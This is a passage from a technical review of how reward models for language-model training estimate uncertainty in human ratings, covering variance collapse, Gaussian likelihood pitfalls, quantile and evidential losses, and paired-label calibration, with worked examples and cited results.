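With such labels, the loss no longer determines the raters' spread. If A and B are both labelled "good" and the soft label for A over B is 0.7, the model can place both means well above the high threshold, set both standard deviations to 0.01 and make the means differ by 0.0074. The preference probability is then 0.7, and the anchor loss is practically zero. Shrinking the standard deviations and the gap between the means in proportion keeps both losses at their minimum, so nothing prevents variance collapse for this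 pair. The uniqueness proof does not apply because it requires the probability of clearing each threshold to be strictly between 0 and 1.

Real models avoid the collapse partly because they cannot predict the scorer perfectly. When a model cannot predict whether Skywork would label a response good or normal, a wider distribution lowers the anchor loss. The resulting standard deviation partly measures how hard Skywork's labels are to predict. It may work well as a warning during policy training, but it is closer to a measure of the model's limited knowledge than of rater disagreement.

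To measure how much people disagree, the developer would have to ask several of them separately whether each response is bad, normal or good, and keep every answer. Anchor labels for only part of the data may be enough. In Fang and colleagues' experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, halving their number reduced accuracy only slightly, although it could affect the variances differently.

### Graded labels without a bell curve

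*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the same three quality levels but not the normal distribution. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every whole score from 1 to 9, taken from the language model's probabilities for those digits. The preference probability is the chance that a score drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the other response, so a tie counts as a failure.

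Comparisons don't determine these distributions either. If seven of ten raters prefer A, the model can give B a 5 with certainty and A a 9 with probability 0.7 and a 1 otherwise. It can also give A a 5 with certainty and B a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 9 otherwise. Both give the lowest possible loss, 0.61, but the first implies that people disagree about A and the second that they disagree about B. The treatment of ties also distorts the distributions. If raters find two responses equally good, giving both the same distribution is never optimal, because identical distributions sometimes tie, which raises the loss. Uniform distributions over the nine scores give a loss of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for distributions that never tie and each win half the time.

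The quality labels add information by assigning scores 1 to 3 to bad responses, 4 to 6 to normal ones and 7 to 9 to good ones. In the simplest version of the method, a pair with a good and a bad response has a loss of

−log P(first response scores 7 to 9) − log P(second response scores 1 to 3)

This is a log loss on the two quality labels, so it is strictly proper for the probability of each level, but it does not affect how the probability is distributed within a level. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* then widens the set of score combinations that count as correct, so that training again pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.9 points on a benchmark of correct answers, but including it means the loss is no longer a plain log loss on the levels.

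The probabilities for quality levels were fairly well calibrated. On RewardBench, a 32-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration error of 10.6% when trained on comparisons alone and 5.2% when trained with quality labels. GPT-4o helped produce both the general training labels and the test labels, so part of the improvement may reflect agreement with GPT-4o. For a separate set of role-play dialogues, six human experts assigned the levels, and a label counted only if at least two agreed. Training on one agreed label per response discards disagreement among the experts, which the distribution could have represented.

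A free distribution matters most for responses that people either love or hate. Suppose 68% of raters call a response good, 28% bad and only 4% normal. With thresholds at 2 and 4, the two-anchor formula gives a standard deviation of about 17 and a mean of about 12, far outside a five-point scale. If nobody chooses "normal", z₁ equals z₂ and the formula has no solution. A model with a probability for each level can report 68%, 4% and 28%, and a log loss on the raters' separate labels would be lowest at those values.

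## Training mean and variance on numerical ratings

Numerical ratings settle what comparisons leave open. If several people mark the same response from 1 to 5, the average of their marks estimates the mean and the scatter estimates the variance. The standard way to train on ratings goes back to 1994, when Nix and Weigend proposed a neural network that outputs both a mean and a variance and learns them with the Gaussian likelihood loss. For a rating y, a reported mean m and a reported variance v, the loss is, leaving out a constant,

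½ log v + (y − m)² / (2v)

The loss is proper, but training only follows its slopes:

slope with respect to m = (m − y) / v

slope with respect to v = (v − (y − m)²) / (2v²)

The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted mean is the prediction error divided by the reported variance, and the gradient with respect to the reported variance is zero when that variance equals the squared error. Each output therefore affects how the other is trained.

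### Poorly scored responses lose their influence

Partway through training, a model's mean might be off by 2 points on one response, with a reported variance of 4, and off by 0.1 on another, with a variance of 0.01. Both variances match the squared errors, so the likelihood loss has no slope that would change them. Its slope with respect to the mean is 0.5 on the first response and 10 on the second. If the loss were half the squared error, the slopes would be 2 and 0.1. Training with the likelihood loss therefore mostly refines scores that are already good, which lowers their variance and further increases their influence.

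*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. After ten million updates with the likelihood loss, the network still fitted part of the wave badly. With squared error, it reached the best possible fit in about a hundred thousand updates. The network trained with the likelihood loss first found roughly the best straight line and raised its predicted variance to match the remaining errors. Errors above and below the line balanced, so the gradient did little to bend it. Once the network began to fit one end of the wave, the predicted variance there fell and the data points at that end dominated the gradient.

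Dividing by v has the same effect on the mean as drawing training points with probability proportional to 1/v. In the sine example, the effective chance of drawing a point from the neglected region fell from about one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand. Seitzer and colleagues saw the same problem in a task where a network predicts how an object slides when an agent acts on it. The typical error was 0.0192 with the likelihood loss and 0.0068 with squared error. The network had given a high variance to the most important data points, those that captured physical interactions.

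Ratings should suffer less from this, because disagreement among raters makes them much noisier than that sine wave. A flat line through the wave has an average squared error of 0.08, which is 800 times the noise variance. Suppose raters' scores for a response have a variance of 0.9 and the model's mean is off by 1.5 points. The squared error then averages 3.15, so the response gets between a quarter and a third of the weight it would have if the mean were correct, which slows learning but doesn't stop it.

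The evidence from reward models is thin. On RewardBench, Lou and colleagues' likelihood-trained models scored 0.3 and 0.7 points below otherwise identical models with a single output. The lower scores fit the theory, but the reported margins of error were 0.1 to 0.4 points, and a benchmark score can't show the cause. The clear demonstrations come from other regression tasks.

### Errors in the mean count as variance

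Even when training goes well, the reported variance that minimizes the loss is the variance of the raters' scores plus the squared error of the model's predicted mean. This holds for every reward model trained with this loss.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) splits the raters' part of the variance into real disagreement between raters and the inconsistency of each rater, who might mark the same response differently on another day. The two can't be separated with only one mark per rater. Suppose raters' considered opinions have a variance of 0.6, their inconsistency adds 0.3, and the model's mean is off by half a point. The best variance for the model to report is then 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5² = 1.15.

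A developer who wants to measure the parts separately can collect extra marks for a sample of responses. Half the squared difference between two raters' marks averages 0.9 in this example, and the remaining 0.25 of the 1.15 is the model's own error. If the same rater marks a response twice and has forgotten the first mark, half the squared difference averages 0.3. Lail points out that both of the raters' parts are irreducible when the aim is to predict one new label, so many uses need only their sum.

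### Memorised ratings drive the variance to zero

A large model can fit its training ratings more closely than new ones. Suppose each response has one rating, and training moves the model's predicted mean a fraction w of the way from the raters' true average to that rating. The raters' variance is again 0.9. The likelihood loss sets the reported variance to the squared error on the training ratings, which is 0.9 × (1 − w)², while the squared error on a new rater's rating is 0.9 × (1 + w²).

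| Fraction w | Reported variance | Squared error on new ratings | Expected loss on new ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 1.125 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 1.629 | 88 |

At w = 0.9, the means are moderately worse, but the variance is 181 times too small. At w = 1, the model reproduces every training rating and the loss pushes the variance to zero. Zero variance is the best report here only on the training set, whereas under squared error on sampled scores it is the best report even with unlimited data.

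*Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Regier, 2026) proves a general version for networks that infer hidden quantities from simulated data. The expected squared error on fresh data exceeds the error on training data by twice the covariance between the training labels and the model's predictions for them, so the gap grows as the predictions follow the individual labels more closely. In one of Regier's training runs, the means improved for 337 passes through the data while the calibration of the variances got steadily worse. Stopping at the best held-out likelihood ended the run at pass 278, which was not ideal for either the means or the variances.

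Lou and colleagues did not see this collapse in their likelihood-trained reward models. They trained for a single pass through the ratings, so the models had little opportunity to memorise them. Collapse is more likely when a developer makes several passes or trains on a small set of ratings.

### Reweighting the likelihood

Seitzer and colleagues propose multiplying each example's loss by a power of its reported variance:

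loss = stop(v^β) × [½ log v + (y − m)² / (2v)]

"Stop" marks a stop-gradient, which means that training treats v^β as a fixed number when it computes the slopes. They become

slope with respect to m = (m − y) / v^(1−β)

slope with respect to v = (v − (y − m)²) / (2v^(2−β))

Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary likelihood loss, while setting it to 1 makes the gradient with respect to the predicted mean the same as for half the squared error. The table uses the two responses from the earlier example.

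| β | Slope for the mean, error of 2 and variance of 4 | Slope for the mean, error of 0.1 and variance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 |

Averaged over many ratings, both slopes are still zero at the true mean and variance, so those values remain a stationary point of training for a model that can set them separately for each response. This requires the stop-gradient. Without it, the loss at β = 1 is ½ v log v + ½ (y − m)², and the best variance is 1/e, about 0.37, whatever the ratings are.

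Setting β to 0.5, which Seitzer and colleagues recommend as a starting point, reduced the typical error on the sliding-object task from 0.0192 to 0.0064. The gain was smaller on twelve standard datasets. There, β = 0.5 statistically tied with the best method for accuracy of the means on seven datasets, compared with five for the ordinary likelihood and all twelve for plain squared error. Replacing the normal distribution with Student's t, which has heavier tails, gave the best or equal-best likelihood on ten datasets, compared with five for β = 0.5. However, its means were no more accurate than those of the ordinary likelihood.

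The value of the weighted loss no longer indicates how good the model is, because the weights change during training, so the developer has to monitor the ordinary likelihood as well. The weighted loss also doesn't protect against memorised ratings, since the mean and the variance are still trained on the same examples.

### Training the mean and the variance apart

Another group of remedies keeps the variance from interfering with the mean. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Skafte and colleagues (2019) that trains only the mean at first, then alternates between the mean and the variance. The developer must choose how long the first phase lasts.

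In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) train the mean and variance outputs together. They train the mean on squared error and use a stop-gradient to prevent the variance from altering the layers that the two outputs share. They prove that this produces the same means as a model without a variance output. For a reward model, this would guarantee that adding a variance output doesn't change the scores.

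The variance output can then use only the features the network learned for predicting the mean. Suppose that accuracy determines a response's average rating, while a sarcastic tone leaves the average unchanged but divides raters. Training a network only to predict averages doesn't reward it for representing tone, so a variance output on its last layer may lack the information needed to predict the disagreement. Jordahn and colleagues give a similar example with two inputs, one of which determines the mean and the other the variance.

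Neither of these methods prevents overconfidence from memorised ratings. Preventing it requires fitting the variance to errors on examples that were not used to train the mean. Nix and Weigend recommended this for small networks, and Jordahn and colleagues have since applied it to large ones. They train the mean as usual, freeze the network, and then use held-out data to train small linear variance outputs attached to its intermediate layers. These layers are more likely to retain information that the last layer has discarded.

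Regier's method, cross-fitting, avoids setting data aside permanently. It divides the data into, say, ten parts and trains ten models of the mean, each on all but one part. Every example then has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it, and a separate model learns the distribution of the resulting errors. This requires ten training runs for the mean, which would take a lot of compute for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, though much less if only the last layer is trained. Both approaches still count errors in the mean as variance, but at the size those errors will have on new responses.

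The remaining option is regularisation. Jordahn and colleagues cite Wong-Toi and colleagues (2024), who penalise complexity in both the mean and the variance. The penalty on the mean stops it from following individual ratings, which leaves some error from which the model can learn the variance. If this penalty is too strong, the mean misses real differences in quality, and the model reports them as variance. If the penalty on the variance is too strong, the variance is nearly the same for every response. The right strengths depend on the data, and finding them takes repeated training runs, which are impractical for large models.

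### Which remedies held up

Jordahn and colleagues compared several of these methods on thirteen tasks, ten of which involved predicting properties of molecules. The next table gives the likelihood loss on test data for four of the tasks. Lower is better. Each arrow goes from the loss straight after training to the loss after the researchers multiplied all of a model's variances by one constant chosen on held-out data.

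| Task | Same variance for every input | Likelihood loss | β-weighted loss | Stirn and colleagues' method | Variance fitted to held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital energy of a molecule | −1.69 | 281 → −1.94 | 62 → −1.92 | 164 → −1.72 | −1.96 |
| Internal energy of a molecule | −2.85 | 28.5 → −2.93 | 30.1 → −2.86 | 27.2 → −2.32 | −3.46 |
| Age from a photograph | 3.43 | 27.4 → 3.37 | 12.1 → 3.32 | 104 → 3.60 | 3.25 |
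| House price | 0.66 | 0.68 → 0.55 | 0.45 → 0.43 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.52 |

On the molecules and photographs, every method that trained both outputs on the same data was extremely overconfident before the correction. The house-price models were not, because their training stopped early, before they could memorise the data. Even after the correction, the β-weighted loss barely improved on a single variance for all inputs when predicting internal energy, and Stirn and colleagues' method did worse than the single variance.

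Fitting the variance to held-out data gave the best result on most tasks and needed little data. In one experiment, 200 held-out examples were enough to beat the models that learned the mean and variance together. The β-weighted loss was the best of the joint methods. When Jordahn and colleagues ranked nine methods by a proper score for prediction intervals, its average rank was 3.2, compared with 6.0 for the ordinary likelihood and 7.9, the worst of all, for Stirn and colleagues' method. That method's guarantee about the means held, but it evidently made the variances worse. The comparison did not include Wong-Toi and colleagues' regularisation.

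The same experiments cast doubt on how often the likelihood loss damages the mean. When training continued until the mean stopped improving, the likelihood loss produced means about as accurate as those from squared error. They were 7% worse on one measure of internal energy and better on several other properties. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers stopped training too soon, when the held-out likelihood was best. Stopping too soon cannot explain the sine wave, which remained badly fitted after ten million updates, but these results suggest that such extreme cases are uncommon.

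Cross-fitting also did well in Regier's tests. On new data, the ratio of squared error to reported variance should average 1. Across three artificial problems, that average reached 1.51 with ordinary likelihood training but stayed within a few percent of 1 with cross-fitting, except in one case where it was 1.15.

Rewriting the likelihood loss in terms of m/v and 1/v is meant to stabilise training, but it has a weaker record. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* the rewritten loss ranked the same as the ordinary form, and *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a physics study, found that it can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise.

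A variance can also be right on average but useless because it barely changes from one input to another. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a robot simulator whose variance output had collapsed under a loss that was not a likelihood. On artificial data, switching to the likelihood loss brought the reported noise from 22 times too small to within 2% of the truth. On the robot data, the switch reversed the collapse, but the model then reported almost the same variance for every input.

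None of these comparisons involved reward models. The molecular labels come from physical calculations with practically no noise, so the variance there is almost entirely the model's own error, whereas much of the variance in ratings comes from disagreement among people. The lesson about held-out data should still apply to reward models, because the argument for it does not depend on where the variance comes from, but the other methods may rank differently.

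### Quantile reward models

A reward model can also describe the spread of ratings with quantiles instead of a variance. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses the pinball loss to train a model to predict 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Each quantile comes from its own linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter language model. Another network weights the attributes based on the prompt and combines them into one distribution of rewards.

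The pinball loss avoids the feedback between mean and variance, because its slope depends only on whether the rating is above or below the reported quantile. A response the model scores inaccurately therefore affects training as much as one it scores accurately. The other problems remain. If the model can't tell good responses from bad ones, the quantiles spread out even where raters agree, and if it memorises a training rating, all 19 quantiles settle on that rating with a loss of zero. Dorka's linear layers have limited capacity to memorise, with up to 60,000 ratings per attribute, but the frozen features may lack the information needed to predict disagreement. Separately trained quantiles can also end up in the wrong order, with the reported 10% quantile above the 15% quantile, for example.

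The way the model combines attributes creates another problem. It takes the weighted sum of the attributes' 5% quantiles as the 5% quantile of the reward, and does the same for every other quantile. This is correct only if the raters who are harshest on one attribute are also the harshest on the rest. Suppose half of raters give a response 1 for helpfulness and 0 for honesty, and the other half do the reverse. With equal weights, every rater's combined score is 0.5, so the raters agree on the total. But the summed quantiles are 0 below the median and 1 above it, as if half of raters had given the response a total of 0 and the other half a total of 1.

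On RewardBench, Dorka's model scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that reports one number per attribute. Dorka attributes the gain to better handling of conflicting labels, but a 0.4-point difference is weak evidence for this. In a second experiment, Dorka trained a policy on a reward that gives extra weight to the low quantiles. The low quantiles of the predicted rewards for its responses rose, and the average did not fall. However, Dorka used the same reward model to train and evaluate the policy, so it is unclear whether human raters would have noticed fewer terrible responses.

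The paper does not test whether 5% of new ratings fall below the 5% quantile, 10% below the 10% quantile, and so on. Dorka also leaves it to future work to train on several conflicting labels for the same response. The reported spread therefore shows how labels vary among responses that give the linear layers similar inputs, and only part of that variation comes from disagreement between people.

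### Short scales and few raters

Ratings on a five-point scale are whole numbers, and small panels often agree exactly. Suppose 80% of all raters would give a response a 4 and the rest would give it a 3, so the variance is 0.16. Three raters chosen at random all give the same mark 52% of the time. When they do, a model that memorises the mark can lower the Gaussian likelihood loss on that response without limit by shrinking its predicted variance towards zero.

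One way to prevent this is to treat a mark of 4 as any value between 3.5 and 4.5. The lowest mark also includes all values below its range, and the highest mark all values above its range. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the normal distribution gives to the mark's range. For a mark of 4 and a predicted mean of 4, the loss is 0.38 at a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.05 at 0.25 and practically zero at 0.1, so reducing the standard deviation further barely lowers the loss. However, the mean and variance then describe an underlying scale instead of the marks themselves.

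Whole-number scales also make some combinations of mean and variance impossible, so the developer can quickly check whether a reported variance could accurately describe individual marks. If the mean mark is 3.5, the variance must be at least 0.25, because nobody can give a 3.5. More generally, for a mean m with fractional part f, the variance must be at least f(1 − f). On a scale from 1 to 5, it can be at most (5 − m)(m − 1), which is 0.76 for a mean of 4.8.

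When several people rate each response, the developer can train the variance prediction directly on the spread of their ratings. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, did this for posts that people had rated for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity on three-point and five-point scales. They trained on the sample variance, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of raters minus one. The expected squared error on this target is lowest when the model predicts the true variance. They compared this direct method with predicting the share of raters who choose each rating and calculating the variance from those shares.

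The two approaches did about equally well. The rank correlation between the directly predicted and the observed variance was 0.39 for offensiveness, 0.42 for hatefulness and 0.31 for toxicity. The models often underestimated how polarized the raters were. Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the observed variance, which was computed from an average of about four, eleven and five raters per post, respectively. If ratings follow a bell curve, the sample variance typically misses the true variance by 71% with five raters and by 100% with three, so even a perfect model would correlate only moderately with the observed variance.

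Unlike the likelihood loss, training on the sample variance of the ratings does not let errors in the model's mean inflate the variance target, because the sample variance measures scatter around the raters' own average. If the model memorises the sample variances, its reported variances become noisy but do not shrink systematically, because the sample variance is correct on average. HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators for most tasks, which is enough for this method if the developer uses the individual ratings.

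### Averaged labels

Often the developer has only one label per response, the average of several raters' marks. Averaging preserves the mean but reduces the variance. If individual marks have a variance of 0.9 and each label is the mean of three independent raters' marks, the labels have a variance of 0.9 / 3 = 0.3, and a perfectly trained model predicts 0.3. That variance is correct for the labels, but anyone who reads it as disagreement between individual raters will underestimate that disagreement by a factor of three.

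Multiplying the reported variance by three is correct only under favourable conditions. If the model's mean has a squared error of 0.2, the reported variance is 0.5, and tripling it to 1.5 also triples the model's error. If the raters are not independent, perhaps because they discussed the response, averaging reduces the variance less. With a correlation of 0.3 between raters, the labels have a variance of 0.48, and tripling gives 1.44. If some labels average three marks and others five, no single factor is right. Rounding the averages to whole numbers adds roughly another 0.08 to the labels' variance.

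These figures follow from arithmetic alone, but they affect how to read published results. Lou and colleagues do not state how the raters' individual ratings were combined into their HelpSteer2 labels. Their model's variance could therefore describe either one rater's rating or an average of several, and a threshold suited to one would be wrong for the other.

Keeping the individual marks as separate training examples removes the ambiguity and also limits the damage from memorisation. If the model learns the exact average of three marks for every training response, training on averaged labels leaves no error, and the variance falls to zero. With separate marks, the raters still differ from their own average, so the reported variance averages 0.6. The model is still overconfident, because this is half the squared error of 1.2 on a new rater's mark.

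## Reporting what the model does not know: second-order losses, paired labels and ensembles

A variance output trained on ratings mixes disagreement among raters with the model's own errors, but a developer choosing which pairs to send to raters next needs to know only about the model's errors.

Suppose a reward model reports a preference probability of 0.7 for two different pairs. For the first pair, the evidence establishes that 70% of raters prefer response A. For the second, the share is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. To express this difference, the model needs a second-order prediction, a probability distribution over the preference probability itself. The usual choice is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b), and for a given mean it becomes narrower as its concentration, a + b, grows. Each vote for A adds one to a, and each vote for B adds one to b, so a uniform belief,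 Beta(1, 1), should become Beta(8, 4) after seven votes for A and three for B.

### One vote per pair reveals only the mean

Let L(Q, A) be the loss when the model reports the distribution Q and the rater prefers A, and L(Q, B) the loss when the rater prefers B. If the model's actual belief has mean p̄, the expected loss of reporting Q is

p̄ × L(Q, A) + (1 − p̄) × L(Q, B)

This formula depends on the belief only through its mean. Being certain that the probability is 0.7 and being evenly split between 0.5 and 0.9 both give a mean of 0.7, so any report has the same expected loss under both beliefs. A report that is best for one is therefore also best for the other, so no loss can be strictly proper for second-order predictions when each pair has only one vote.

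In 2023, Bengs and colleagues tried to prove the stronger claim that two broad kinds of loss are not even proper. The first kind is almost continuous and gives a lower loss exactly when the report's mean puts more probability on the observed label. The second kind sometimes does the opposite. With two possible labels, the second kind's conditions imply that some report has a higher loss than another whichever label the rater chooses, so a model that minimises its loss would never give that report. They acknowledge that the two kinds do not cover every loss and word their conclusion cautiously.

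For the first kind, the January 2023 version of the theorem is too strong. The Brier loss applied to the mean of the reported distribution is a counterexample. It meets the conditions, and it is proper because a truthful report ties for the lowest expected loss with every other distribution that has the same mean. The proof fails for this loss because it requires a belief that satisfies a certain inequality, and no such belief exists. The practical conclusion still holds, because a loss that ignores the spread gives the model no reason to report the spread truthfully. This follows from the argument from the mean, which requires neither set of conditions.

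That argument assumes that the loss compares one report with one vote. It doesn't rule out starting from a prior and updating it, which Bengs and colleagues consider unavoidable, or collecting several votes on the same pair.

### Evidential losses

Evidential methods nevertheless train a network to output a second-order distribution from single labels. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined the losses these methods use. One common design takes an ordinary loss and averages it over the reported distribution. If that distribution has mean m and variance v, the average Brier loss is

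(m − y)² + v

This is the same sum that collapsed the variance of reward models trained on sampled scores. The loss is lowest when the variance is zero, so it trains the model to report exact knowledge of the preference probability. In a coin example from Bengs and colleagues, the learner minimises the loss by reporting full certainty in the observed share of heads, whether it has seen ten tosses or a million.

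To prevent this, many methods add a penalty of λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reported distribution and the uniform one. Suppose a share q of the votes on a pair favours A. If the averaged loss is the log loss, the best report is

Beta(1 + q/λ, 1 + (1 − q)/λ)

A Bayesian update would add one to the tally for every vote, whereas this loss adds 1/λ in total, however many votes there are. The table shows the standard deviation of the best report when 70% of votes favour A.

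| Votes for A | Averaged loss, no penalty | Penalty with λ = 0.1 | Bayesian update from a uniform belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.131 | 0.045 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0 | 0.131 | 0.014 |

The penalty gives the right answer only when λ is one divided by the number of votes. A reward model also learns about each pair from similar pairs, and the amount of this evidence varies, so no single λ is right for every pair. For numerical ratings, deep evidential regression, a popular method, has a similar fault. Bengs and colleagues show that its loss can favour a flatter distribution even when the model has learned the truth.

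### A Bayesian reward model that reads examples

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, use a loss of this type in a reward model that adapts to new preferences without retraining. The user places N labelled comparisons in the model's input, ahead of the pair to be judged. For each of the two responses the model outputs a utility u and a confidence s. Together these define a Beta distribution over the preference probability, with

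mean = σ(u(A) − u(B))

concentration = softplus(s(A)) + softplus(s(B)) + 1

where softplus(x) = log(1 + e^x), which keeps the concentration positive. The loss is the log loss averaged over this distribution, plus λ/N times the divergence from the uniform distribution.

Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single labelled pair, the loss has exactly one minimum, with a concentration of 2 + N/λ and a mean of (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ). With N = 8 examples and λ = 0.1, the concentration is 82 and the mean is 0.988. This finite optimum improves on the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the probability for a single vote to 1.

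However, the optimal concentration does not depend on any label. If a share q of raters prefers A, the formula for evidential losses applies with λ/N in place of λ. The next table uses N = 8 and λ = 0.1.

| Share of raters who prefer A | Best mean | Best concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.988 | 82 |
| 0.7 | 0.695 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 82 |

So the regulariser and the number of examples set the optimal concentration. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers it from 82 to 18 with the same preference data. It is sensible for confidence to grow with the number of examples, but the optimal concentration does not depend on their content. Eight contradictory or irrelevant examples give the same value as eight consistent, relevant ones. A trained network may still report different concentrations for pairs with the same N, but these differences come from the limits of the network or its training, since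 the optimum is the same for all such pairs. In the paper's training runs, a smaller λ went with a higher concentration, as the formula predicts.

The paper's calibration test does not examine the concentration. Hong and colleagues reversed a fraction of the example labels and measured how often the model then chose the reversed preference on new pairs about moral dilemmas. They treated a match between the two fractions as ideal. The average gap between them fell from 0.099 with eight examples to 0.076 with 64, and a language model used as a judge did worse at every number of examples. But an honest model would score worse on this test than the trained model did. If 30% of the examples are reversed, an honest model should report 0.3 for the reversed preference on each new pair, so it would choose the original preference every time. Its average gap over the eleven fractions tested would be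 0.18, more than twice the trained model's gap with 64 examples.

In an ablation on a different dataset, the penalty did affect this measure. With 32 examples, the gap was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same inputs, 0.25 for the new loss without the penalty, and 0.10 with it. The penalty evidently makes the model respond more gradually to mixed examples, which may be useful for steering.

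Hong and colleagues also trained a policy to solve mathematics problems, using softplus(s) × u as the reward for each response. It solved 53.8% of a test set, compared with 51.4% for a policy trained with a Bradley-Terry model and 50.4% for one trained with an exact answer checker. With λ = 0.5, their policy solved 50.2%. The gain is weak evidence for the reported confidence, because the reward depends on the zero point of the utilities, which training on comparisons does not determine. For example, if two responses have utilities of 1 and 2 and confidence factors of 3 and 1, their rewards are 3 and 2, and the first response gets the higher reward. Subtracting 3 from both utilities changes no preference probability, but the rewards become −6 and −1, and the second response gets the higher reward.

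### Two votes on the same pair

A second vote on the same pair provides information that a single vote lacks. Both raters face the same preference probability p, so if they judge independently, the chance that both prefer A is p². Averaged over the model's belief about p, this equals the square of the mean plus the variance of p. The two beliefs from the start of this section therefore give different probabilities that both raters prefer A.

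| Belief about p | Both prefer A | One vote each | Both prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for certain | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

An ordinary log loss on the three outcomes is strictly proper for these probabilities, so reporting the right belief gives a lower expected loss, but the difference is small. If the second belief is right, reporting the first raises the average loss by 0.018 per pair, and it takes about 170 such pairs before the votes favour the right belief by twenty to one.

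Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, built a training method on this idea. Their model predicts the first label, then predicts the second after seeing the first. A model that already knows the preference probability gains nothing from this peek. One that doesn't know it should revise its prediction. Under the second belief, a first vote for A raises the probability of another vote for A from 0.7 to 0.53 / 0.7 = 0.757. The size of the revision gives the variance:

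variance of p = P(A) × (P(A again after one A) − P(A)) = 0.7 × 0.057 = 0.04

This is the variance of an even split between 0.5 and 0.9. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model's predictions for pairs of labels are calibrated if and only if the model is second-order calibrated, meaning that among all the items it treats alike, the true probabilities have the mean and variance it reports.

The definition avoids an objection from Bengs and colleagues, who argue that the ideal training data for a second-order prediction would be samples of the true probability, and that these cannot exist because each item has only one true probability. Across the items that a model fails to distinguish, however, p varies, and paired votes show how much. The reported variance therefore describes the model and the population of items, and a developer can check it.

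Second-order calibration also limits how often the true probability can be far from the reported one. If a second-order calibrated model reports a variance of 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 0.02), the true probability differs from the reported one by more than 0.09 for at most 5% of such items. This guarantee holds on average over items from the same source as the paired labels, so it doesn't apply to a prompt on a subject those labels didn't cover.

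Johnson and colleagues tested the method on photographs that more than 50 people had each labelled, so the true share of people choosing each label was nearly known. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the middle of each image. The table compares the variance each method reported with its actual squared error, both summed over the classes. All the methods trained on the same labels, but only the last two used them as pairs.

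| Method | Standard task: reported | Standard task: actual | Harder task: reported | Harder task: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Paired labels, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Paired labels, Gaussian-process output | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder task, but its reported variance did not change. Its members had all underfitted in similar ways, so they agreed with each other even when they were wrong.

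Paired labels do not protect against memorisation. A model that memorises a split vote gives "one vote each" a probability of 1. Its mean is then 0.5 and its probability that both votes go to A is zero, which implies a variance of −0.25. Johnson and colleagues saw negative variances on their small dataset and added a penalty to discourage them.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) studies models that predict the whole mixture of true probabilities among items the model treats alike. It shows that k independent labels per item are enough to estimate the first k moments of that mixture. Two labels determine the mean and the variance, but many mixtures share both. For example, a mixture in which p is 0.3 with probability 0.2 and 0.8 otherwise has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.04, the same as the even split between 0.5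 and 0.9, so two labels cannot distinguish them. Three labels can, but the difference is small. The chance that all three raters prefer A is 0.415 for the new mixture and 0.427 for the even split.

Two labels per item are enough to divide the variance of a vote into rater disagreement and the model's ignorance. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's estimate of the disagreement part is correct on average over items with the same prediction. They also describe how to add this to an existing model by grouping items by the model's ordinary prediction, then using the repeated labels in each group to learn how the true probabilities vary within it.

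A reward model could use the two outputs of the in-context Bayesian model for this purpose, with a different loss. For a Beta distribution with mean μ and concentration τ, the chance that two raters both prefer A is

μ × (μτ + 1) / (τ + 1)

With μ = 0.7 and τ = 4.25, this gives 0.53, the same value as an even split between 0.5 and 0.9. A log loss on the outcomes of paired votes would fit the concentration τ to data instead of letting λ determine it.

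### Whether preference data meet the assumptions

Both papers assume that the labels for an item are independent draws from the same distribution, and both tested their methods on data other than human preferences. Datasets with several raters per pair, such as MultiPref, which has four, clearly have enough votes, but whether those votes are independent depends on how the developer assigned the raters and what happened to the votes afterwards.

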